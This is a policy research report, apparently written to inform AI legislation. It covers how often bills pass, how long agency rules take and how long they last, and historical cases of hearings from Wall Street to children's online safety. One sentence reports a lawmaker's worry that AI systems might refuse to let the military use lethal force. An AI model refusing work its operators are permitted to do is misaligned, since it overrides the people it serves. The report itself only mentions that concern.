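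The bias can also make hearings look less useful than they are, for example if a chair holds one to satisfy supporters of a bill that has no chance. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need something that affects whether a hearing takes place but not the bill's other prospects, such as a snowstorm that closes the Capitol. Ban and colleagues used a similar outside shock, the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment, but they studied who testified rather than which bills passed.

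Any effect of hearings also has to be judged against how few bills become law at all. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* gives these totals:

| Congress | Measures introduced | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th (2025–2026, so far) | 19,835 | 140 | 0.7% |

The counts of measures introduced probably include resolutions that could never become law, which makes the shares enacted look somewhat too low. Legis1 counts 101 laws in the first 534 days of the current Congress, to about June 2026. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that Congresses since 1989 have passed more than 380 bills on average, and attributes much of the recent shortfall to divided control of Congress and the White House.

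AI bills are no more likely than other bills to become law. Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). At the 118th Congress's overall rate, two or three of the 181 bills from 2023 would become law. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 measures on labelling AI-generated content, including ten federal bills. Six US state measures and the European Union's AI Act became law, but none of the federal bills passed. Most of the failed bills lapsed when a legislative session ended.

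These rates understate Congress's productivity because it often puts the text of one bill inside another. Hundreds of bills from the 118th Congress became law within larger packages, according to the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*. An AI safety bill could therefore fail on its own but become law as part of a defence or spending bill, in which case it would not be included in a count of AI bills with their own public law numbers.

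### Commissions and informal forums

Expert commissions usually produce a written report with recommendations, so researchers can later check which recommendations the government adopted. Jordan Tama did this for national security commissions in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) and found that commissions set up in response to a crisis had more influence. The crisis itself may explain part of that influence, because Congress and the president are readier to change policy after a disaster and might have adopted some of the recommendations without a commission. Tama's finding still suggests that an expert report on AI would have a better chance after a serious incident than at other times.

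Informal forums are much harder to study because most produce neither the official transcripts nor the published summaries used to build datasets on hearings. Guests at a forum do not usually agree on joint recommendations either, so researchers cannot count how many the government adopted. Other informal work is also understudied. Selin (2023) points out in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that most studies of oversight measure only one activity, usually hearings, although committees also investigate through staff reviews and written reports.

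Some informal meetings become public. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable at which House subcommittee members from both parties voiced fears about AI. One Democrat worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive government data, and one Republican worried about AI systems refusing to let the military use lethal force. Members may speak more openly in such settings, but without comparable transcripts, researchers can't use Park's grandstanding score to check.

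Hearings without a bill are probably the closest equivalent to a forum that studies have measured. Ban and colleagues' results suggest that a forum's organisers would also invite many researchers and company representatives. But the balance of views at a forum depends more on the organisers, because House and Senate rules protect the minority party's right to call its own witnesses at a hearing, and no such rule applies to a forum. The nine AI forums of 2023 are too few and too alike to test statistically whether forums lead to laws. They are effectively a single case, because the same senators organised all of them on one subject within a few months.

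## Studies of how agency rules are made and how long rules and statutes last

Agency rules are easier to study than forums because agencies publish dated proposals and final rules in the Federal Register. Researchers can measure how long a rule took, compare the proposal with the final version, and check years later whether the rule is still in force.

### How long a rule takes

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traces 16 rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The quickest, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on electronic shareholder forums, took eight months, and the slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on drug labelling for physicians, took nearly 14 years. The averages below, in years, come from GAO's dates for four rules at each agency.

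| Agency | Before the proposal | From proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The sample does not represent all rules, and the starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates. Staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. If an agency first needs new authority from Congress, as it might for a rule on testing AI models, the years of rulemaking begin only after the statute passes.

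The size and complexity of a rule did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took. Officials also pointed to shifting priorities and the number of internal and external reviews. They told GAO that a statutory or court deadline can speed up a rule, so Congress has some control over the pace.

White House review seems to account for little of the delay in rulemaking. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (Legal Planet, 2016) reports that for economically significant rules, it took up 5.8% of the total time on average, or about three months of a four-year rulemaking. That figure leaves out any informal review before the agency officially submits its draft. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that also found barely any link between White House review and how long rulemaking took.

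### The dispute over "ossification"

Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has become slow and difficult, or "ossified". McGarity (1992) made the best-known case for this view in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, arguing that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews burdened agencies so heavily that they were looking for ways to avoid rulemaking. Courts added to the burden by taking a "hard look" at whether an agency had explained its reasoning and answered every important comment.

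*Justice Denied* (McGarity 2013), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a decline in workplace health rulemaking. In its early years, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and other substances. Its output fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and it issued no significant health standard under President George W. Bush. McGarity said other agencies had turned to guidance documents, product recalls and individual enforcement cases instead of writing rules.

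Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using the 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years before and after the end of 1975, roughly when ossification was supposed to have begun.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
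| Finished rules completed within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Finished rules completed within a year | 90% | 65% |

Rules took longer in the later period, but the department issued over 50% more of them per year and abandoned barely more proposals. Yackee and Yackee (2010) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* for all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006.

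The Yackees think the number of rules depends largely on what Congress asks for. In 1968 a mine explosion in Farmington killed 78 coal miners, and the next year Congress passed a mine safety act that required the department to write standards. The Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. The Fish and Wildlife Service's output nearly tripled after the Endangered Species Act of 1973. In both cases the agency produced more rules because Congress had passed a law, which suggests that rulemaking is often a way of carrying out legislation rather than a substitute for it.

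*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) made three objections to the Yackees' study. The Yackees measured only the time after a proposal, when much of the work is already done. They counted every rule, although ossification affects mainly the hundred or so economically significant rules that agencies issue each year. And they compared the wrong periods, since courts had begun slowing rulemaking well before 1975.

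The first objection is strong. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce inferred from this ratio that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years. That inference goes too far, because it applies figures for toxic air pollution to rules on matters such as hunting and grazing, and because it starts from rules that took two years after the proposal, when most took less than one. For a rule that took one year after the proposal, the same ratio gives a total of less than four years.

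The two sides disagree less on the second objection than they seem to. McGarity conceded that the process works reasonably well for routine rules and even for many major ones, but he saw problems with "high stakes" rules, which start or greatly expand a programme, or set a precedent that could cost an industry a great deal. The first binding federal rule on frontier models would fit that description. As Pierce acknowledged, most studies of such rules cover only one or a few cases, so nobody has a reliable average for them.

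### Peanut butter and the decline of formal rulemaking

Formal rulemaking, the trial-like procedure, can take far longer. In the standard example, the FDA announced in 1959 that some companies had replaced up to 20% of the peanuts in their peanut butter with cheaper oils. It proposed a minimum of 95% peanuts, then lowered this to 90% in 1961. Manufacturers objected, and the agency suspended the order, revised it, and issued a third version in 1965. The manufacturers then asked for a public hearing, which the food law allowed.

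The hearing alone lasted 20 weeks and produced nearly 8,000 pages of transcript, according to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*. The final order setting the standard came in July 1968, nine years after the first proposal.

By then the dispute was about three percentage points of peanut content. Skippy and Peter Pan, which together had 36% of the market, contained about 87% peanuts under the FDA's definition. Skippy's maker wanted its hydrogenated peanut oil to count as peanut. Peter Pan contained 9.6% dextrose, a sweetener, which left almost no room for anything else under the 10% limit on non-peanut ingredients.

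Both companies challenged the order and lost in the Third Circuit in *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1970). The judges were willing to assume the evidence might also support 87%, but they held that the choice between two reasonable figures belonged to the agency. They upheld the order even though the companies showed that its allowance for adjusting peanut oil would permit a product with only 68% peanuts.

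The 10% limit appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Peanut butter* (2017), and Counsel Stack's *Tree Nut and Peanut Products* still listed the section in June 2026. When companies developed lower-fat versions in 1994, the FDA told them to call the products "spreads" or petition for a new definition. But the FDA history describes the hearings as proof that strict recipes wasted time and money and hurt both businesses and consumers. The agency moved towards ingredient and nutrition labels instead. A rule can therefore last for half a century without being a good one. An AI testing threshold that took nine years to settle would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

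The Mercatus Center's *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking* argues that formal rulemaking shows the public that an agency has taken criticism seriously, because a rule cannot stand unless the evidence at the hearing supports it. Cross-examination at these hearings could be useful with AI companies, which know much more about their models than regulators do.

The procedure became rare after the Supreme Court's *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973), a case that arose from a shortage of railway freight cars. In 1966 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission more power to set the fees that railways paid to use one another's cars, so that railways would return borrowed cars sooner and buy more of their own. The statute let the commission make rules "after hearing". By May 1969 the commission had collected data but set no new fees, and members of a Senate subcommittee complained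 that it was holding too many hearings and doing too little.

That December the commission proposed a schedule of fees and invited written statements. It adopted a revised version without an oral hearing, and two railways sued. The Court ruled 6–2 for the commission. Written submissions were enough because the statute used the words "after hearing" rather than "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", the phrase that triggers the trial-like procedure. Few statutes use the longer phrase, and agencies could now avoid formal rulemaking under most of the others. The episode fits Feinstein's finding that congressional hearings can influence agencies. The senators could not set the fees themselves, but the commission already had that power and acted within seven months.

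### Who gets a rule changed

Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but businesses comment the most. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the Yackees examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such pattern for other commenters. This may be partly because companies send better technical information or ask for more practical changes. A study of this kind cannot easily separate these effects from political pressure.

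Much of the influence on a rule comes before the agency publishes a proposal for comment. Courts can reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal, and Wagner, Barnes and Peters concluded, in a passage that Pierce quotes, that a rule must be "essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage" to survive. Anyone who wants a large change therefore has to reach the agency early. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, their study of air toxics rules, found that industry had far more informal contact with the EPA before the proposal than public interest groups did. Industry also submitted about four-fifths of the comments, while public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules.

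The White House also influences agency rules. GAO found that White House review led to changes in 10 of 12 rules, including changes to the regulatory text in five of those 10. After the review, one FDA rule required makers of dietary supplements to keep samples for two years instead of three.

An AI rule would probably attract a similar mix of comments, and industry would still have the advantage seen in the witness lists at AI hearings. Unlike a hearing, though, notice and comment requires the agency to answer significant comments, including those from a small safety group, and a court can send the rule back if the agency fails to. Companies have the same right and far more lawyers. McGarity described them hiring consultants to attack every detail of a rule, knowing that the agency could not safely leave any attack unanswered.

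### What happens to rules afterwards

Agencies often change rules after finalizing them. According to Pierce, Wagner and her co-authors found that the EPA kept changing a high proportion of its air toxics rules for years after issuing them, in response to lawsuits and petitions for reconsideration.

Agencies are much less willing to reopen a rule on their own initiative. McGarity explained that after the expense of writing a rule, an agency has good reason to leave it alone. The EPA must review its national air quality standards every five years but has rarely finished on time unless someone sued. An agency might therefore never use its power to update an AI rule. A statute might have to set a deadline for each review and let outsiders sue if the agency missed it.

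Since 2017, Congress has also become much more willing to cancel rules under the Congressional Review Act. It had used the Act once before then, according to Harvard EELP's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration* gives the later totals.

| Period | Rules cancelled |
|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 1 |
| Trump's first term | 16 |
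| Biden's term | 3 |
| 2025 | 22 |

President Trump signed 38 of these 42 resolutions (Ballotpedia, 2025). Congress passed only 72 laws in its 2025 session, according to the National Archives' *119th Congress*, and nearly a third of them only cancelled an agency's decision. Still, 42 resolutions are very few compared with the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year.

Some of the 2025 targets were older. Jones and Revesz (2026), in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, list a plan for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska that dates from April 2022. Congress could cancel it more than three years later because GAO determined that the plan counted as a rule under the Act. The agency had not treated it as a rule or sent it to Congress, so the usual time limit had not run out. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* argues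 that this broad use of the Act is illegal and could unsettle countless older decisions. An agency that issues AI testing guidance would be wise to submit it to Congress even if it doubts it has to.

The Act matters more because rulemaking is slow. If an agency started each of the 16 rules in GAO's sample on the day a president took office, eight would be final before the next Congress's lookback period, which usually begins the summer before the president leaves. One would be finished during that period, and the other seven would still be unfinished when a new president took over and could drop them. A president who wants a lasting AI rule would have to start it almost immediately after taking office.

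### Rules that rest on old or vague statutes

A court can also strike down a rule if it decides that Congress never authorised it. For 40 years, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may consider the agency's views.

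The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. Under the old doctrine, judges had largely upheld both the rules and their repeal. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati applied *Loper Bright* and struck down the restored rules because it read the communications statute differently from the commission. An AI rule based on a statute from before modern AI would face the same risk. But *Loper Bright* can also protect rules, because if a court agrees with an agency's reading, the next administration can't abandon the rule merely by claiming that the statute means something else.

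The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Requiring a licence to train frontier models could well be such a decision. The doctrine has also been applied to presidential power. In February 2026 the Court held, 6–3, that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

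An old statute can sometimes support a new rule. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some kits for assembling guns at home, because the Act's wording covered them. Congress can also still delegate power to agencies. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, within constitutional limits, and in June 2025 the Court upheld Congress's delegation of power to set the charges that pay for telephone and internet subsidies. These decisions make a new AI statute more valuable, because a sentence that plainly tells an agency to set and revise a testing threshold would give its rule a much better chance in court than a creative reading of an older law.

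### How long statutes last

Statutes change more than people often assume. In a 2008 article, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long Congress took to amend major federal laws. They found that a law's stability depended on the political conditions when it passed and on what happened later. The bargain that gets an AI bill through the Senate could therefore affect how soon a later Congress amends it, though an amendment may strengthen the law or bring it up to date.

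In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and rejected the common belief that such programmes are practically immortal. A programme was more likely to end when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since the programme began. Lewis found a similar pattern among agencies. However, many of the programmes in the 2010 study needed money from Congress every year. A legal duty on AI developers would stay in force without a new appropriation, though the office that enforced it might not survive without one.

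None of these studies measures whether rules or statutes on the same subject last longer, so comparing the two requires combining different kinds of evidence.

| | Agency rules | Statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Just over four years on average in GAO's sample, after Congress has granted authority; high-stakes rules may take longer | Weeks if party leaders are determined; most bills never pass, and all must start again after two years |
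| Access | Anyone may comment, and the agency must answer significant points; businesses comment most and seem to gain most | Committees choose most witnesses and may ignore them; interest groups also lobby members directly |
| Expertise | Specialist staff, and a written explanation that a court can review | Committee staff and witnesses; no duty to explain the choice or use the evidence |
| Survival | Exposed to lawsuits, a new rulemaking and, if recent or never submitted to Congress, the Congressional Review Act | Repeal usually needs 60 Senate votes; amendment is common, and programmes can lose their funding |
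| Updating | Possible without Congress, but agencies often avoid it | Needs another statute |

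## Historical cases of hearings that did and did not lead to binding rules

Tracing individual laws from the first hearing to today's rules can show how a hearing, a bill and a disaster combine to produce a law, which averages cannot show. Three Senate investigations, into Wall Street, medicines and cars, ended in laws that still bind those industries. Hearings on online privacy and social media since 2018 have produced no general law on either subject.

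### Wall Street, 1932–1934

In March 1932, more than two years after the stock market crash, the Senate authorised its Banking and Currency Committee to investigate how people bought, sold and borrowed shares. President Hoover had asked for an inquiry because of rumours that speculators were deliberately driving prices down. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, the committee made little progress for eleven months. Bankers refused to hand over internal records, and witnesses easily evaded questions.

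In November 1932 the Democrats won the White House and the Senate. Kuttner (2026) writes that Peter Norbeck, the committee's outgoing Republican chair, decided to give the investigation one last try. Several people turned down the job of chief counsel before Norbeck hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor. Pecora subpoenaed the largest banks' records, and the committee's staff read thousands of documents to prepare for the testimony. The inquiry eventually cost more than $250,000 and filled 12,000 printed pages, according to Time.

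Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, the country's second largest, gave some of the most damaging testimony. He admitted earning $1.2 million in 1929 and selling bank shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. He also conceded that the bank had made bad loans to Cuban sugar companies. It had then issued $50 million in shares and, without telling investors, used the money to buy control of the sugar business. Mitchell had broken no law, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, so his testimony was a good argument for new legislation. He resigned soon afterwards.

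Congress then passed three major laws in just over a year. The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies to disclose their finances before selling new shares to the public. The Banking Act of June 1933, often called Glass-Steagall, separated commercial banks from investment firms and created federal deposit insurance. The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 regulated trading in existing shares and set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stockbrokers and business groups petitioned against the 1934 bill, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Senate Records*, but the opposition was too weak to stop it. The committee published its final report ten days after President Roosevelt signed the bill.

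The banking bill predated Pecora's investigation. Senator Carter Glass, a member of the committee, had worked on banking reform since 1930, and the Senate passed a version of the bill in January 1933, weeks before Mitchell testified. Roosevelt's advisers wrote the securities bills only after he took office in March. The hearings therefore built support for an existing banking bill and created demand for securities bills that had not yet been written.

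Both securities laws are still in force. In 1999 Congress repealed the main barriers between commercial and investment banking, but deposit insurance remains. The 1934 act has lasted partly because it left so much to the SEC. One section forbids deceptive practices that break rules the commission writes. In 1942 the SEC wrote its general rule against fraud, which prosecutors still use against insider trading.

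It is hard to say how much of this Pecora caused. The committee had the same subject and subpoena power throughout, but it achieved little before he arrived and a great deal afterwards, which suggests that skilled staff matter. But the election came at almost the same time, and a wave of bank failures early in 1933 would have pushed any Congress to act.

### Prescription drugs, 1959–1970

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began hearings on the drug industry. *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* (Higby, 2017) describes them as hearings on price fixing. According to an FDA historian, Kefauver thought patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

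Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked, and would have limited drug patents to lower prices. In June 1962, Senate staff and administration officials met with drug industry lawyers and weakened the bill without telling Kefauver. After two and a half years of hearings, a strong law looked unlikely.

The following month, Americans learned how narrowly they had escaped the worst of the thalidomide disaster. The sedative caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had distrusted the safety data from the company that wanted to sell it in the United States and kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW. The company withdrew its application once the link to birth defects became clear, but about 20,000 American patients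 had already taken the drug in loosely supervised trials.

The *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962. Both chambers passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them on October 10, less than three months after the story appeared.

The new law was only loosely related to the disaster. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market using the FDA's existing power to refuse unsafe drugs. The law's most important new requirement, proof that a drug was effective, came from Kefauver's bill. As Kingdon's theory would predict, the disaster explains why the law had the votes to pass when it did, but much of its content came from the hearings. The law left out the patent limits, which addressed Kefauver's original concern.

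Companies also had to report adverse reactions to the FDA, which took over regulating prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The effectiveness requirement applied to drugs already on sale as well. According to the Neal Museum (2024), government contractors spent years checking drugs approved between 1938 and 1962.

The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that the law required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a drug worked. Congress did not say what made an investigation adequate. The FDA published a rule on this in 1969 without taking comments first, and a federal court struck it down for that reason. The agency then went through notice and comment and reissued the rule in May 1970.

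Drug companies waited nearly eight years for the 1970 rule, which required, among other things, a comparison with a control group, such as patients who received a placebo or another treatment. A later version is still in force. A law requiring developers to show that an AI model is safe would need a similar rule specifying which tests count.

### Car safety, 1965–1966

Traffic accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft, but it left cars to the states, and more than half of the states had no vehicle inspection law. Carmakers blamed drivers and roads. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), Ford marketed a car on its safety features in 1956, and when it sold poorly, the industry stopped advertising safety.

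Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. Over the next year, his subcommittee held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Ralph Nader, a lawyer who was finishing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book on dangerous car design, advised the subcommittee as an unpaid consultant.

Nader testified on February 10, 1966. The next day, two men followed him into a Senate office building. The subcommittee's staff director told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." General Motors had arranged for private detectives to look for something to discredit Nader, and they had questioned his friends and relatives about his private life. On March 22, the head of General Motors apologised in a televised hearing. Nader's book became a bestseller.

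President Johnson had already sent Congress a vehicle safety bill on March 2. Ribicoff thought the administration's timetable was far too slow because it would not have required new safety features before the 1970s. The Senate Commerce Committee held seven more hearings on the bill, heard from another 40 witnesses, and strengthened it. Ban and colleagues describe this sequence, in which committees first study a subject and later test support for a specific bill.

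The Senate passed the bill 76–0 in June. The House passed its own version 317–0 in August, and negotiators from the two chambers generally kept the stronger House provisions. Johnson signed the law on September 9, 1966, less than 18 months after Ribicoff's first hearing. The trade newspaper *Automotive News* complained that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

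The act ordered the government to write safety standards and banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them. Inspectors could enter factories, and manufacturers had to tell owners about defects. To do the work, Congress also created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Early standards required dual braking systems, collapsible steering columns and shatterproof windscreens.

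The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits these legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. That estimate is probably too high, because roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also improved. But even a small fraction of it would make the Ribicoff hearings among the most useful Congress has held.

### The long fight over airbags

The 1966 act began a long dispute. In 1967 the government issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars, but few people wore them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive restraints", mainly airbags and seat belts that fasten automatically, which protect people without any action on their part. By 1983 there had been about 60 rulemaking notices on the standard, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983, reproduced by FindLaw).

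In 1972 the Department of Transportation required passive restraints in the front seats of all cars built after August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead install a device that kept a car from starting until the front-seat occupants buckled their belts. Most chose this device, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it and gave itself the power to veto future passive restraint standards by a resolution of both chambers.

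Three administrations then reversed one another. In 1976 President Ford's transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. In 1977 President Carter's secretary, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. The agency estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under President Reagan, the agency rescinded the requirement before any carmaker had to comply.

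The agency was responding to a change in carmakers' plans as well as to politics. In 1977 it had expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the agency concluded that the standard might save few lives despite costing about $1 billion.

Insurance companies, which pay for crashes, challenged the decision in court. In June 1983 all nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags. If detachable belts did not work, the agency could have stopped accepting them and kept the rest of the standard. Five justices also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly.

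The decision required the agency to give better reasons or change its mind, but did not order anyone to install an airbag. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, added that an election was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess its rules, as long as it stayed within the law. *State Farm* therefore protects a rule only from careless repeal. An administration that wanted to repeal an AI testing rule would have to address the evidence behind it and consider obvious alternatives.

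The Court had decided *Chadha* a day earlier. Its reasoning also made the 1974 veto over restraint standards unusable, because that veto bypassed the president.

In July 1984 Reagan's next transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that largely restored the 1977 requirement. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, passive restraints had to be in 10% of each company's cars built after September 1, 1986, rising to 25%, then 40%, and finally 100% after September 1, 1989. During this period, carmakers got extra credit for using airbags. The requirement would have ended if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat belt laws by April 1989, but too few did.

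Dole decided against requiring airbags alone because they would add about $320 to the price of a car, many people were afraid of them, and they did not reliably protect small children who were out of position. New York State argued that she should have gone further, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1986.

Congress settled the choice of technology in December 1991, as part of a highway funding law. It ordered the department to amend Standard 208 so that all cars built after August 1997 would have airbags for both front seats, with lighter trucks following a year later. By then some carmakers were already fitting airbags as standard and had less reason to fight the requirement. It is now in section 30127 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*.

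The airbags soon needed changes because some inflated so forcefully that they killed children and small adults, a group Dole's department had worried about in 1984. In 1997 NHTSA temporarily relaxed its standard so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags less forceful (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, 1997). Congress ordered a longer-term fix in 1998, and a rule in 2000 required airbags designed to cause fewer injuries. The agency could make these changes without asking Congress to repeal the airbag requirement.

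It took nearly 30 years to get from the first proposal for passive restraints to airbags in every new car and light truck. The statute that gave the agency its power stayed in force throughout, but the rule changed with almost every administration until Congress wrote its main requirement into law. In 1966 Congress did not know which technology would work, and it might have chosen badly if it had named one in the statute. In this case the best results came from letting an agency experiment first and having Congress legislate once most of the evidence was in, although earlier airbags might have saved lives.

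### Online privacy since 2018

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress for two days. Reports had just revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Members of both parties said that Congress should act, and dozens of hearings on technology companies followed.

Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. It would have limited the data companies could collect and given people the right to see, correct and delete their information. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that Californians would lose protections. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee,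 thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The bill lapsed in January 2023.

Many technology companies had lobbied on the bill, but some of the objections that stopped it came from people who wanted stronger rules. A wide committee vote was little indication of whether party leaders would schedule the bill for a vote or the other chamber would accept it.

The FTC achieved somewhat more with powers it already had. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. In 2022 it asked for public comments on a possible general privacy rule but never proposed one. A 1975 law requires slower procedures for such rules than ordinary notice and comment. The commission had much clearer authority over data from children under 13 because Congress had passed a law on that subject in 1998. It began reviewing its children's rule in 2019 and finished a major update in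 2025.

In April 2024, a year after TikTok's chief executive testified, Congress did pass a law aimed at one social media company. It required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The law was part of a foreign aid package, and supporters defended it mainly on national security grounds. President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement, so even a clear statute did not guarantee a quick result.

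### Children's online safety bills

Children's safety seemed a more promising subject. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave senators internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) a few months later. At a hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg apologised to parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. That July the Senate passed KOSA and a related privacy bill 91–3, but the House never voted on them.

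In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. It would require online platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). KOSA would impose a stricter "duty of care", making platforms responsible for preventing harms including eating disorders and depression. The House sponsors changed their bill to let states pass stricter laws. This won over the committee's senior Democrat but not the senators who support KOSA.

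*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, by Hagen (2026), reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously in August. Its sponsors then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Members in both chambers treat the duty of care as non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

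In mid-November some senators hoped to pass a narrower measure as part of the annual defence bill. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped the abuse happen, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, by Mollenkamp (2026). On November 17 a Senate subcommittee held another hearing, on the gaming platform Roblox. The day before, the subcommittee's chair and senior Democrat had introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. A legal scholar testified that without that bill, the right to sue might mean little.

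### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why some hearings led to general laws.

| Case | Visible disaster | Subpoenas and staff | Drafted bill | Agency able to act | Organised opposition | General law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, 1932–1934 | Crash and bank failures | Effective from 1933 | For banking, but not for securities | SEC created in 1934 | Brokers and business groups | Yes |
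| Drugs, 1959–1962 | Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | FDA | Drug companies | Yes |
| Cars, 1965–1966 | 49,000 deaths a year, but no single disaster | Small staff, helped by Nader | Yes, from March 1966 | Created by the act | Carmakers | Yes |
| Privacy, 2018–2022 | Data scandal | Available | Yes | FTC, with slow procedures for a general rule | Technology companies, and defenders of state laws | No |
| Children's online safety, 2021–2026 | Individual deaths and leaked research | Yes | Yes | FTC, mainly for children's data | Technology companies and free-speech groups | Not by mid-November 2026 |

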